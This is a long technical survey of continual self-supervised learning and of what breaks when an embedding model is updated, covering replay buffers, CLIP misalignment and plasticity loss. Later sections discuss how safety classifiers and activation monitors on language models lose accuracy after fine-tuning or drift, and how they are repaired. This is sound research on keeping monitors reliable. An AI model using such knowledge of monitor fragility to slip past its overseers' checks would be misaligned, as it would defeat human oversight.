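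Averaging less of the teacher might sacrifice little, because most of the benefit comes from a small part of it. Pham and colleagues applied momentum to one part of BYOL's teacher at a time and copied the rest from the current student. Averaging only the first layer gave 43.1%, no better than no averaging. Averaging only the projector, a small network on top of the encoder that developers discard after pre-training, gave 59.6%, close to the 62.0% for a fully averaged teacher. On a data stream, a teacher with only its projector averaged would have an up-to-date encoder and a projector that changes slowly. Pham and colleagues proposed this design to save computation and tested it only on fixed data, so its value under drift is a conjecture.

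The bias claim could be tested directly by training several copies of one method on images in chronological order, with the same batch size but a different teacher momentum for each copy. If the teacher preserves old bias, the copies with high momentum should do worse just after an abrupt change in the data. If the bias is only a delay, they should catch up within a few thousand steps.

Other researchers have deliberately used slow teachers when data change. *Contrastive Mean Teacher for Domain Adaptive Object Detectors* (2023) uses one to adapt object detectors to a new kind of image without new labels. The teacher labels the new images, and the student learns from those labels. The paper describes the teacher as an ensemble of previous models, whose smooth changes give the student stable targets. A teacher that updated faster would pass on the student's latest mistakes sooner.

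*CTP* (2023) deliberately makes the teacher retain what earlier models learned. It trains an image-text model on a series of tasks, and the teacher starts each task as a copy of the model from the previous one. An ordinary teacher would gradually replace those weights with the student's, but this one is continually updated with weights from both the previous model and the current student. The aim is to avoid forgetting older data, which are still valuable in that setting. If old labels have become wrong, as when diagnostic criteria change, the same design would prolong the error.

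## Does training on data in the order it arrives damage the representation?

It can, and the damage ranges from about one percentage point to almost complete failure. Image encoders trained without labels on a few large chunks of data, one after another, end up nearly as good as encoders trained on everything at once. On unshuffled video, an encoder may learn almost nothing unless the training program stores a varied set of old frames. When researchers trained CLIP in phases, it lost more than half of its ability to match older pictures with their captions, but its image embeddings stayed almost as useful for training a new classifier. Long training can also leave a network less able to learn from new data, even if its earlier training data were shuffled.

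### What order adds to imbalance

With a fixed dataset, shuffling gives every batch roughly the same mix of classes, and even a class with only five pictures appears in every pass. In a stream, neighbouring items tend to be alike; for example, consecutive video frames show the same room, and photographs uploaded on one day often show the same event. A batch therefore contains less information than its size suggests. If the stream is too large to store, the encoder also sees each item only once or a few times, whereas pre-training on ImageNet often takes hundreds of passes.

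Later updates can also overwrite earlier ones. Each training step lowers the loss on the current batch, so if nothing in that batch resembles the old data, the loss doesn't penalise a change that ruins the old data's embeddings.

Replay reduces this problem but may not remove it. *Overcoming Domain Drift in Online Continual Learning* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that in supervised training new data usually produce larger gradients than stored data, so the embeddings of old classes still move and can become entangled with those of other classes. This fits the classifier's update rule, in which an image pulls its class vector with weight 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. A new image with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.8, sixteen times the 0.05 weight of a stored image with p = 0.95.

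### Seeing each image once

Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta (2022), in *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning*, built a separate stream to test each of these effects. They trained a small ResNet with SimSiam, which teaches a network to represent two views of an image similarly without using negatives, and measured linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

One experiment tested the effect of a single pass on 20 million photographs from Flickr. The probe's accuracy was 32.3% after one pass and 41.9% after ten. A second version of the experiment added a buffer of the 64,000 most recent photographs and drew ten training batches from it for every batch that arrived. With this buffer, accuracy after one pass was 41.8%, although the buffer held only 0.3% of the photographs at any time. The lower accuracy after a single pass therefore came mostly from too few updates, and reusing recent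 images was enough to fix it.

Such reuse has a limit. With only a million photographs and 200 training batches for each batch that arrived, the same buffer gave 36.4%, compared with 41.7% for 200 ordinary passes. A buffer four times as large gave 38.8%, which suggests that the encoder had been overfitting to the images in the smaller one.

### When neighbouring images are nearly the same

Suppose that two neighbouring items in a stream are near-duplicates with probability p, and that items d places apart are near-duplicates with probability pᵈ. Among b consecutive items, the expected share of near-duplicate pairs is

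S(b) = 2 / (b(b − 1)) × Σ (b − d) pᵈ,  with d running from 1 to b − 1

Suppose each item has probability p of coming from the same scene as the one before it, and items from the same scene are near-duplicates. If p is 0.99, about half of the pairs in a batch of 256 consecutive items are near-duplicates. Drawing the batch at random from a buffer of the latest 64,000 items reduces that share to 0.3%. But if the scene changes so slowly that p is 0.9999, the share in the random batch is still 26%. A buffer of recent items keeps near-duplicates rare only if it covers much more time than a typical scene lasts.

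Purushwalkam and colleagues therefore designed a minimum redundancy buffer (MinRed), which stores varied items rather than recent ones. When the buffer is full, it discards the stored item with the smallest distance to its nearest neighbour in the feature space.

They tested it on two video sources. One stream joined clips from Kinetics, a large video collection, with either 16 or 64 frames from each clip. The other was KrishnaCAM, nine months of first-person video of one graduate student's life. The table gives the probe's ImageNet accuracy, in percent, with buffers of 64,000 frames.

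| Stream | No buffer | Recent frames | MinRed | Shuffled frames, no buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, 16 frames per clip | 17.7 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Kinetics, 64 frames per clip | 7.6 | 11.7 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| KrishnaCAM | 0.4 | 1.7 | 17.9 | 19.2 |

An encoder trained on KrishnaCAM video in its original order learned next to nothing, with ImageNet accuracy close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Shuffling the frames raised accuracy to 19.2%. Because both encoders learned from the same frames, this is the clearest evidence that order alone can ruin a representation.

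The failure here likely occurs because training on a batch from a single scene does little to make the encoder represent anything that distinguishes one scene from another. In other contrastive methods, part of the harm could also come from false negatives, because the loss would push apart frames that show the same thing, but SimSiam has no negatives.

MinRed has a weakness that these tests would not reveal. It measures redundancy using the encoder's embeddings, so if the encoder confuses two similar species, their pictures look redundant. The buffer may then discard the examples that the encoder needs to learn the difference.

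To test the effect of changing subjects, the researchers divided the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection into four groups of related classes. The stream moved gradually from one group to the next. Every method became less accurate on earlier groups as training went on, but MinRed's accuracy fell the least. A buffer of recent images fills up with the new group soon after the change, while MinRed still holds images from earlier groups.

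Overall accuracy also showed signs of levelling off as new groups arrived. The researchers suspected the falling learning rate or the network's fixed size, but in preliminary experiments neither a constant learning rate nor a network that grew at intervals helped much.

### Training on a few large chunks

Many organisations receive data in large chunks, for example one web crawl at a time, and can shuffle and reuse each chunk. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021) studied this milder case in *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*. They pre-trained more than 500 models, mostly with MoCo v2, and made 200 passes through each chunk before moving to the next.

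Three of the four streams divided ImageNet into four chunks. In the random-image stream, every chunk contained all 1,000 classes. In the random-class stream, each chunk contained 250 randomly chosen classes. In the distant-class stream, the researchers grouped the classes so that the chunks differed as much as possible in meaning. The remaining stream used DomainNet, which shows the same classes in five styles, including photographs, paintings and quick line drawings.

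For the ImageNet streams, they trained linear probes on 12 other datasets. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between an encoder trained on the four chunks in sequence and one trained on all four at once.

| Stream | Trained with labels | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 4.83 | 1.04 |
| Random classes | 10.68 | 1.13 |
| Distant classes | 15.75 | 4.62 |

The random-image stream is a control, because its distribution never changes. MoCo v2 lost about a point on it just from training on the chunks one at a time. Changing the classes at random added a tenth of a point to that loss. Only the distant classes made a clear difference, of about 3.6 points.

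Hu and colleagues then tried two standard remedies on the distant-class stream. One was replay of 10% of each old chunk. The other was memory aware synapses (MAS), which estimates how strongly each weight affects the encoder's output and penalises changes to the influential ones:

loss = contrastive loss + λ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the previous chunk, and Ωᵢ is its estimated influence. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. MAS alone reduced the gap from 4.62 to 3.17 points, and MAS with replay reduced it to 2.10. On DomainNet, replay alone closed the gap in a test with five labelled examples per class.

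The researchers conclude that joint training may be unnecessary for encoders trained without labels. It also takes longer when data keep arriving. Adding the fourth chunk took 16.6 hours, or 20.0 with replay, while retraining on all four took 66.6.

The conclusion is less certain for long streams. In an experiment that split 2,000 classes at random into eight chunks, the gap grew with the number of chunks, although it stayed modest and replay reduced it. A team that updates an encoder every month would pass eight chunks within a year.

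An average over 12 unrelated datasets can also miss what an encoder has forgotten about its earlier data. To measure this, the researchers classified images from earlier chunks by their nearest neighbours in the feature space. On the distant-class stream, later training lowered MoCo v2's accuracy on earlier chunks by 13.2 points on average, much more than the 4.6-point gap on other datasets. A supervised encoder lost 40.4 points. On the random-image stream, later training raised MoCo v2's accuracy on earlier chunks by 3.6 points.

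To explain why models trained without labels forget less, Hu and colleagues suggest that this training leads to flatter minima, where the weights can move further before performance suffers. They searched for the most harmful change to the weights, up to 10% of their overall size. On the random-image stream, the supervised encoder lost 47% of its accuracy under this change, while MoCo v2 lost only 14%.

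On the distant-class stream, however, the figures were 19% and 12%. The two methods were closest in flatness on the stream where they differed most in forgetting, so flatness explains at most part of the difference in forgetting.

### When two encoders stop agreeing

CLIP depends on agreement between an image encoder and a text encoder, so unlike a single encoder, it can fail because the two stop agreeing. Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information*, trained CLIP from scratch on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. They then continued training on Flickr30K, divided at random into five parts, without access to the earlier data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the correct match first.

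| Test | After COCO | After five Flickr30K phases | Trained on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, image to text | 14.7 | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| COCO, text to image | 10.6 | 4.7 | 11.7 |
| Flickr30K, image to text | 16.9 | 20.6 | 30.1 |
| Flickr30K, text to image | 12.0 | 16.1 | 22.5 |

The model lost more than half of its performance on COCO, and its image-to-text matching on Flickr30K improved less than a third as much as a jointly trained model's did.

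A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen without the encoders forgetting what pictures or captions contain. Each embedding is a direction on a circle. A photo of a heron points to 0° and its caption to 10°, while a photo of a stork points to 40° and its caption to 50°. The heron photo is 10° from its caption and 50° from the stork's, so the model matches it correctly.

If further training turns all four embeddings by 60°, the angles between them and the matches stay the same. If it instead turns the photos by 60° but the captions by only 20°, the heron photo ends up at 60°, its caption at 30° and the stork's caption at 70°. The two photos are still 40° apart, and so are the two captions, but the heron photo is now 30° from the correct caption and 10° from the wrong one, so the model matches it to the stork's caption.

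Ni and colleagues found much the same pattern in CLIP. By the end of training, the embeddings of 99.8% of the COCO test images and 98.9% of the captions had turned more than 30° from their original direction. But the image embeddings had largely turned together, as had the caption embeddings, since the angle between two embeddings changed by at most 10° for 74% of image pairs and 87% of caption pairs.

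The image and caption representations turned by different amounts. In the first Flickr30K phase, 72.5% of the image representations turned by more than 30°, compared with 23.8% of the caption representations. Over the five phases, the angle between image and caption changed by more than 10° in about a third of the pairs that the model had matched correctly.

Training on new data can keep the photo and caption encoders aligned in the directions those data use while the encoders drift apart in directions that only the old data use. This is possible because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and new data may use only some of them. On the circle, turning all photos by one angle and all captions by another would mismatch the new pairs too, so training would correct the mismatch.

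The paper's proof shows that a rotation can turn correct matches into wrong ones, for instance by reversing every vector, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a rotation.

Linear probe results also support the geometric explanation. A probe trained on the image embeddings before the Flickr30K phases scored 30.1% on ImageNet, and a new one trained after them scored 28.1%. Rotation doesn't hurt a new probe, because the probe learns its boundaries from the rotated embeddings, but it could hurt a classifier trained before the rotation.

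The researchers also tested a remedy, Mod-X, which trains the new model to reproduce the previous model's similarities between images and captions in the current batch. It skips images that the previous model matched wrongly. Without any stored data, Mod-X ended with 14.5% on COCO and 27.9% on Flickr30K for image-to-text matching.

A larger experiment shows that misalignment is only part of the problem. Ni and colleagues divided about ten million web image-caption pairs from CC12M into ten random chunks and trained CLIP on them in sequence, starting from random weights. The final model scored 17.4% on COCO image-to-text matching, compared with 34.4% for joint training. This time the ImageNet probe also scored lower, at 35.1% compared with 47.3%, so the image embeddings themselves were worse. Mod-X raised the two sequential scores only to 22.1% and 41.6%.

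### Why the studies reach different answers

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested frozen encoders by training new classifiers on them, which a rotation of the representation doesn't affect. Ni and colleagues mainly tested matching, which fails as soon as the encoders are no longer aligned. The COCO experiment lost two points on the probe, and would look like another success for sequential training if that were the only measure.

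The amount of data in each phase may also matter. Each part of Flickr30K had about 6,000 images, and CLIP was trained on it for 35 passes with the learning rate restarted at its full value. Hu and colleagues used chunks of about 320,000 images each. A network trained for many passes on a small set is more likely to overfit to it and overwrite what it learned earlier.

A large shift in subject matter can do more harm than dividing the training into phases. Ni and colleagues also started from OpenAI's CLIP and trained it on product pictures from online shops, with a much lower learning rate. Image-to-text matching on COCO fell from 50.1% to 36.8% after five phases. It still fell to 39.8% when they trained on all the product pictures at once, so most of the loss came from the new subject matter. When they trained on COCO and Flickr30K instead, split randomly into five parts, the score rose to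 59.7%, compared with 63.6% for training on all of that data at once.

Distribution shift cannot explain every difference. Both groups ran an experiment with random chunks, so the distribution never changed. MoCo v2 scored one point below joint training on its probes, while CLIP scored twelve points below. CLIP was trained on ten chunks rather than four and had a second encoder to keep aligned, but the comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed to its larger gap.

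Replay gives mixed results for similar reasons. A method that stored 3,000 examples did far worse than Mod-X in the COCO experiment, while replaying 10% of each chunk worked well for MoCo v2. At web scale, keeping even 10% of the old data would require a lot of storage.

Of these streams, only KrishnaCAM follows the order of real time. Researchers chose the order of the others, so the results show how order can affect an encoder, not how several years of gradual change on the web would affect it.

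### Does an early start make a network learn worse?

Forgetting affects what a network learned from old data, while loss of plasticity means that, after long training, the network learns new data more slowly or less well than a fresh network would. An encoder can have either problem without the other.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found a related effect. They trained a network on a random half of an image collection until it converged, then continued training it on the whole collection. This is a warm start, because the second stage begins with already trained weights. For comparison, they trained a network with random initial weights on the whole collection. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the warm-started network usually did worse on new images. The table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18 trained with Adam, a common optimiser.

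| Collection | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 |

Neither drift nor forgetting can explain these gaps. The two halves came from the same distribution, and the network still trained on all the old images in the second stage. Even replaying all the old data would not have closed the gap, because the starting weights caused it. When the researchers supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images and continued training after each, the gap widened as more data arrived.

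A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause harm. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size removed this harm, but they in effect restarted training, since it took about as long as from a random start and the final weights had little in common with the warm-start weights.

Ash and Adams point to the gradients, which after a warm start are much larger for unseen images than for familiar ones, much as Lyu and colleagues describe for replay. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a constant below 1 and adds a little noise before the new data arrive. Shrinking makes the network less confident about familiar images, so their gradients grow again, but it mostly doesn't change which class the network predicts. With a constant of 0.6, the network trained much faster than one started from random weights and matched its accuracy.

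The experiments used no data augmentation or learning-rate schedule, which are both standard in practice and might change the size of the gap. The results also do not mean that pre-training is harmful. Pre-training on one collection often helped when the researchers then trained on a small new one. With more new data, a random start frequently did better. The amount of new data at which this happened depended on the data and the model, and the researchers could not predict it.

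### Loss of plasticity over many tasks

A warm start involves one change of data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied repeated changes in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They found that, on ImageNet and reinforcement-learning problems, standard methods gradually lost plasticity until deep networks learned no better than a shallow one. The result held across a wide range of networks and training settings. An earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes a problem based on ImageNet with thousands of tasks, far more than the number of chunks in the studies of Hu or Ni.

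Researchers disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the weights grow during training. Many networks rescale the signal between layers, so the direction of a weight vector matters more than its length. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 5.7°, but the same step turns a vector of length 10 by 0.6°. A network with large weights may therefore learn more slowly from updates of the same size.

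Another possible cause is a buildup of dormant units, which respond so weakly to every input that they add little to the output. Continual backpropagation, a remedy from Dohare and colleagues, finds these units and gives them new random weights.

Whether the network is nonlinear may also matter. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks without nonlinear functions do not lose plasticity. This is consistent with the results of Ash and Adams, who found no significant harm from a warm start in logistic regression, a linear classifier. However, linear networks alone are not a solution, because they can learn only linear features.

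### Does it happen in large-scale pre-training?

The evidence so far, which comes from language models, suggests that loss of plasticity occurs, but only late in training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, on eight languages in turn. They trained on five billion tokens of each language before moving to the next, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

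At first, most models learned Vietnamese faster after more practice on the other languages. Later the trend reversed in every model. The two smallest began to worsen right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The changes were small. At its best, the largest model's score had improved by a little over 1.5%.

The researchers fitted a formula for the point at which the trend reverses:

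T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling a model's size multiplies the training needed to reach the reversal by about 1.8, which is less than proportional. With the unrounded exponent, the formula predicts a reversal after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

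Both predictions are for sizes well beyond those the team tested, and the formula fitted two of the eight models poorly. Springer and colleagues (2025), cited in the paper for comparison, found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, but seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent sign of this after 2 trillion. These results agree with the formula, although the tests were different.

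To test whether order was responsible, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too. In the largest, with 27 million parameters, performance fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one after another. Shuffling therefore does not prevent the loss, though changing data may speed it up.

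The usual explanations, dormant units and growing weights, did not account for when the models lost plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the share of dormant units stopped growing early in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three models that the paper examines in detail. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while performance got worse.

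These results apply to contrastive encoders only by analogy. They measure how well a language model learns new text, and a model that learns slowly can still have good embeddings for data it has already learned. The harm would appear at the next update, when the encoder has to learn from new data.

Developers may be able to reduce the damage during pre-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that language models pre-trained with a stronger penalty on large weights gained more from fine-tuning. Some of these models were worse than others straight after pre-training but better after fine-tuning, so a team that picks its model by pre-training loss alone may choose one that adapts poorly.

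## Why do classifiers fail when the encoder beneath them is updated?

A classifier is trained on the embeddings of one encoder, and a new encoder may map the same inputs to different embeddings. An old classifier usually performs at chance on an encoder that started from different weights. It often loses little performance on a fine-tuned version of the same encoder, although some classifiers become unusable. Retraining a classifier usually takes little compute and restores nearly all of the lost performance. A search index is harder to update because it stores an embedding of every item, so a full upgrade means encoding the whole collection again.

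### How a better encoder can break a working classifier

One team might embed a few thousand labelled comments, train a linear classifier to recognise the toxic ones, and use it as a safety filter. Another might embed ten million documents once and store the vectors in an index, so that each search only has to embed the query. When the encoder's developers retrain it on newer data, the filter and the index still depend on the old encoder's vectors.

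Suppose the old encoder represents each comment by two numbers. Toxic comments scatter around (1, 0) and harmless ones around (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A classifier that flags comments whose first number is positive is wrong about 2% of the time. The new encoder separates the classes better, with toxic comments around (0, 1.5), harmless ones around (0, −1.5), and the same scatter. A new classifier that used the second number would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. But the old classifier still uses the first number, which is now unrelated to toxicity, so it is wrong half the time.

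A smaller rotation can be harmless. If the classes had moved just as far apart but rotated by only 30°, the old classifier would misclassify about 0.5% of inputs, fewer than it did with the old encoder.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such turns, and CLIP's embeddings turned even when training continued from existing weights.

### A safety classifier under simulated drift

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much change a safety classifier can tolerate. The test used 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection with human toxicity ratings. The encoders were Qwen-0.6B, a language model that had only been pre-trained, and Qwen-4B-Instruct, which had also been trained to follow instructions. Each comment's embedding was the vector at its last token, scaled to length 1, with 896 or 1,024 coordinates. The classifier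 was a logistic regression.

The researchers altered the test embeddings rather than updating either model. They rescaled the altered embeddings to length 1 and left the classifier unchanged. Gaussian drift adds separate random noise to each embedding, directional drift adds the same vector to all of them, and subspace drift combines each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself. The parameter σ sets the size of the change.

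Without drift, the classifier's AUROC was 85% to 90%. With drift below σ = 0.01, it fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028 it was 49.75%, no better than chance, and it stayed near chance at larger values.

The classifier's confidence hardly reflected the failure. Accuracy dropped to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Logistic regression is confident when a score is far from zero, and noise can change a score's sign without reducing its distance from zero. A team that monitored only average confidence could therefore miss the failure.

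Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two models differ in size as well as in training.

### How large is a drift of 0.02?

The paper describes σ = 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1°. This is correct for directional drift, which adds a single vector of length 0.02. But Gaussian drift adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the d coordinates, so the whole noise vector has a length of about σ√d, which is 0.6 for d = 896.

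In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given embedding. The embedding and the noise therefore form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the cosine of the angle between the old and new embeddings is

cos θ ≈ 1/√(1 + σ²d)

For d = 768, a common size, and σ = 0.02, the cosine is 0.87 and the angle is about 29°. For the smaller Qwen model, which has 896 coordinates, the angle is 31°. The seemingly sudden failure between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.028 corresponds to a change from 17° to 40°, so the experiment doesn't show that a classifier fails after a 1° turn.

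The result for directional drift is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same constant to every score of a linear classifier. That can ruin accuracy by pushing all the scores to one side of the threshold, but it leaves their order unchanged, and AUROC depends only on order. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 should change the order only slightly. Yet the paper reports an AUROC of roughly 46% to 52% for all three kinds of drift at their largest size, which suggests that the experiment may have differed from its description.

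Gaussian drift is also a poor model of an encoder update. It moves each comment in its own random direction, whereas retraining an encoder tends to move similar comments together. The random movement destroys information that even a new classifier could not fully recover. Sahoo and colleagues caution that their drift may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of drift in real updates as an open question.

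### What happens between real model versions

The outcome depends largely on whether the new model started from the old one's weights. *RELAY* (Wang, Qin and Zhang, 2026) tested upgrades to search systems that use a caption to find its image. The table gives Recall@1, the percentage of searches that rank the correct image first, averaged over COCO and Flickr30K.

| Upgrade | Old encoders | New query encoder, old index | New encoders, new index |
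|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B to a fine-tuned Qwen 2B | 61.1 | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| CLIP to Qwen 2B | 50.1 | 0.06 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2B to Qwen 8B | 61.1 | 0.03 | 75.6 |

Choosing images at random would score about 0.06%, so the old index was useless to a new query encoder that had started from different weights, even when both encoders were from the Qwen family. The fine-tuned encoder, however, searched the old index better than its predecessor had, a case like the 30° turn in the example.

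In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved linear classifiers between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The classifiers performed at chance, even though the two models' internal vectors have the same number of coordinates.

Classifiers transfer much better when one model descends from the other. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained classifiers to recognise unsafe requests from the internal vectors of four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger one. In the successors, the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. Even so, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe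 and unsafe requests share alarming words.

These angles are similar to the 31° that Gaussian drift produces at σ = 0.02, but the outcome is very different. A linear classifier's score depends only on an embedding's position along one direction, so movement at right angles to that direction has no effect. If the turn had been the only source of loss and the two classes formed equal round clouds, the classifiers would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the reasoning models. They kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the turn was in directions that do not affect their scores.

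A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works. On another collection, OR-Bench, the classifiers wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage in a larger test. The test covered two language models, four kinds of classifier and twelve updates, or 2,520 combinations when layers and training samples are counted separately. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. About 14% of the classifiers on fine-tuned models fell below an AUROC of 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

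The two studies disagree partly because results depend on the task. In Duan's tests, classifiers for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, but those trained on XSTest, the collection Tsatsos used, did so in only 8%. A good result on one safety task is therefore weak evidence about another. The studies also differ in how they chose layers, since Tsatsos selected the one that worked best on the training prompts, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers.

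Small drops in AUROC can also come with larger practical losses. Duan's harmful-request classifiers lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Fine-tuning usually changes an encoder less than years of further pre-training does. The closest evidence on further pre-training comes from *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), which trained probes on early checkpoints of a language model to predict its performance and tested them on later ones. One design, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another, based on LoRA, fell from 0.67 to 0.56. How well a classifier works after an update can therefore depend as much on its design as on the update.

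### Retraining the classifier

Retraining the classifier on the new embeddings is the most dependable fix. In 42 cases that Duan examined, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the new embeddings still contained the needed information and only the old decision boundary was wrong.

The computation is small, but the team needs the original labelled examples because the new encoder cannot process stored vectors. When many teams share an encoder, coordinating the update can take longer than the computation. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a production system in which engineers cannot retire an old embedding version until every downstream model has been retrained, which often takes months or quarters.

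### Re-embedding the stored data

An index can be rebuilt without labels, but the new encoder has to run on every stored item. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that this takes days of accelerator time for hundreds of millions of documents. The old encoder and index usually stay in service until the new index is complete. Search quality doesn't drop in the meantime, but the system has to store both indexes.

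A team can spread the work out by letting the old index nominate candidates. For each query, the system retrieves, say, 50 documents with the old encoder, encodes any that still lack a new embedding, and ranks them with the new encoder. If the collection has N documents, and each of m queries brings up K candidates, the expected share of the collection encoded so far is at most

1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

With a million documents, 50 candidates and 6,980 queries, the limit is 29%. Zhao and colleagues measured a lower figure, 25% to 27%, because popular documents come up for many queries. When they upgraded from the MiniLM encoder to bge-base, this method came within 0.0023 of the new encoder's Recall@10 of 0.8805, where Recall@10 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten. Encoding a full set of 50 documents during a search took 31 to 187 milliseconds, depending on the model. The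 method only postpones the remaining encoding, since the team must still encode every document before it can retire the old index.

### Learning a map between the two spaces

If the new space is roughly a rotation of the old one, a team can estimate the rotation and undo it. It embeds a sample of items with both encoders, giving pairs of a new vector bᵢ and an old vector aᵢ, and finds the rotation R that minimises

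Σᵢ ‖R bᵢ − aᵢ‖²

Finding the orthogonal matrix R that best maps the new encoder's embeddings onto the old encoder's is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. The system then encodes each query with the new encoder, multiplies it by R and searches the old index. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) tested this map, another linear map and a small neural network, each fitted on 20,000 pairs of old and new embeddings. The maps recovered about 94% to 99% of the new model's Recall@10 and added less than 10 microseconds per query. For a much older kind of encoder, which averages word vectors, the best map recovered only 71.5%.

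Zhao and colleagues object that maps should instead be compared with the old encoder. A team that doesn't want to re-embed its collection could keep using that encoder, so a map is useful only if it does better. In the MiniLM upgrade, the old encoder had 95% of the new one's recall, while the best of five kinds of map reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, maps beat the old encoder in only one pair, by at most 0.004.

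The two studies also define a correct result differently. Vejendla counts the items that the new encoder would have retrieved, while Zhao and colleagues use human judgements of relevance. Vejendla's baseline is also puzzling, because new queries supposedly achieved 59% to 72% of full recall on the text collections without any map, although the two encoders produce vectors of different lengths (384 and 768 coordinates). In describing the experiment, Vejendla doesn't explain how such a search was possible.

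Maps can still be worthwhile when the upgrade is large. When Wang and colleagues upgraded from Qwen 2B to Qwen 8B, a method that only rotates the new queries scored 66.8% on the old index, while the old system scored 61.1%. The method reached 88% of the new system's score, which is below the range Vejendla reports.

A classifier needs a much less accurate map than a search engine does, because it has to separate two classes rather than rank a million items. In a targeted test, Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit maps from updated models back to their base models, and the maps repaired all 111 failing classifiers. The standard was lenient, since a classifier counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Fitting a map also requires running both models on the same prompts, so it has to be done before the old model is discarded.

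Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angles to a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors, so they do not need to fit a map. Rotating the whole space leaves these angles unchanged. Classifiers trained on these angles kept between 85% and 99% of their above-chance AUROC, on average, when moved to a different model. But one that predicted whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct scored only 52% when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while a classifier trained on that model reached 78.5%. Independently trained models therefore do not always arrange information in the same way, even after allowing for rotation.

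### Training the new encoder to remain compatible

Developers can instead prevent the mismatch during training. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) calls an update backward-compatible if the new model's embeddings can retrieve items from an index of old ones. Developers usually achieve this by adding a loss term that ties new embeddings to old ones. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) notes that existing methods require retraining the new model, which is expensive, and that the constraint can make the new model perform worse.

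Wang and colleagues reduce both problems by training the query encoder and the document encoder in turn. They first fine-tune the new query encoder to search the old index, then freeze it and train the new document encoder to match it. After re-encoding the whole index, they can fine-tune the query encoder again.

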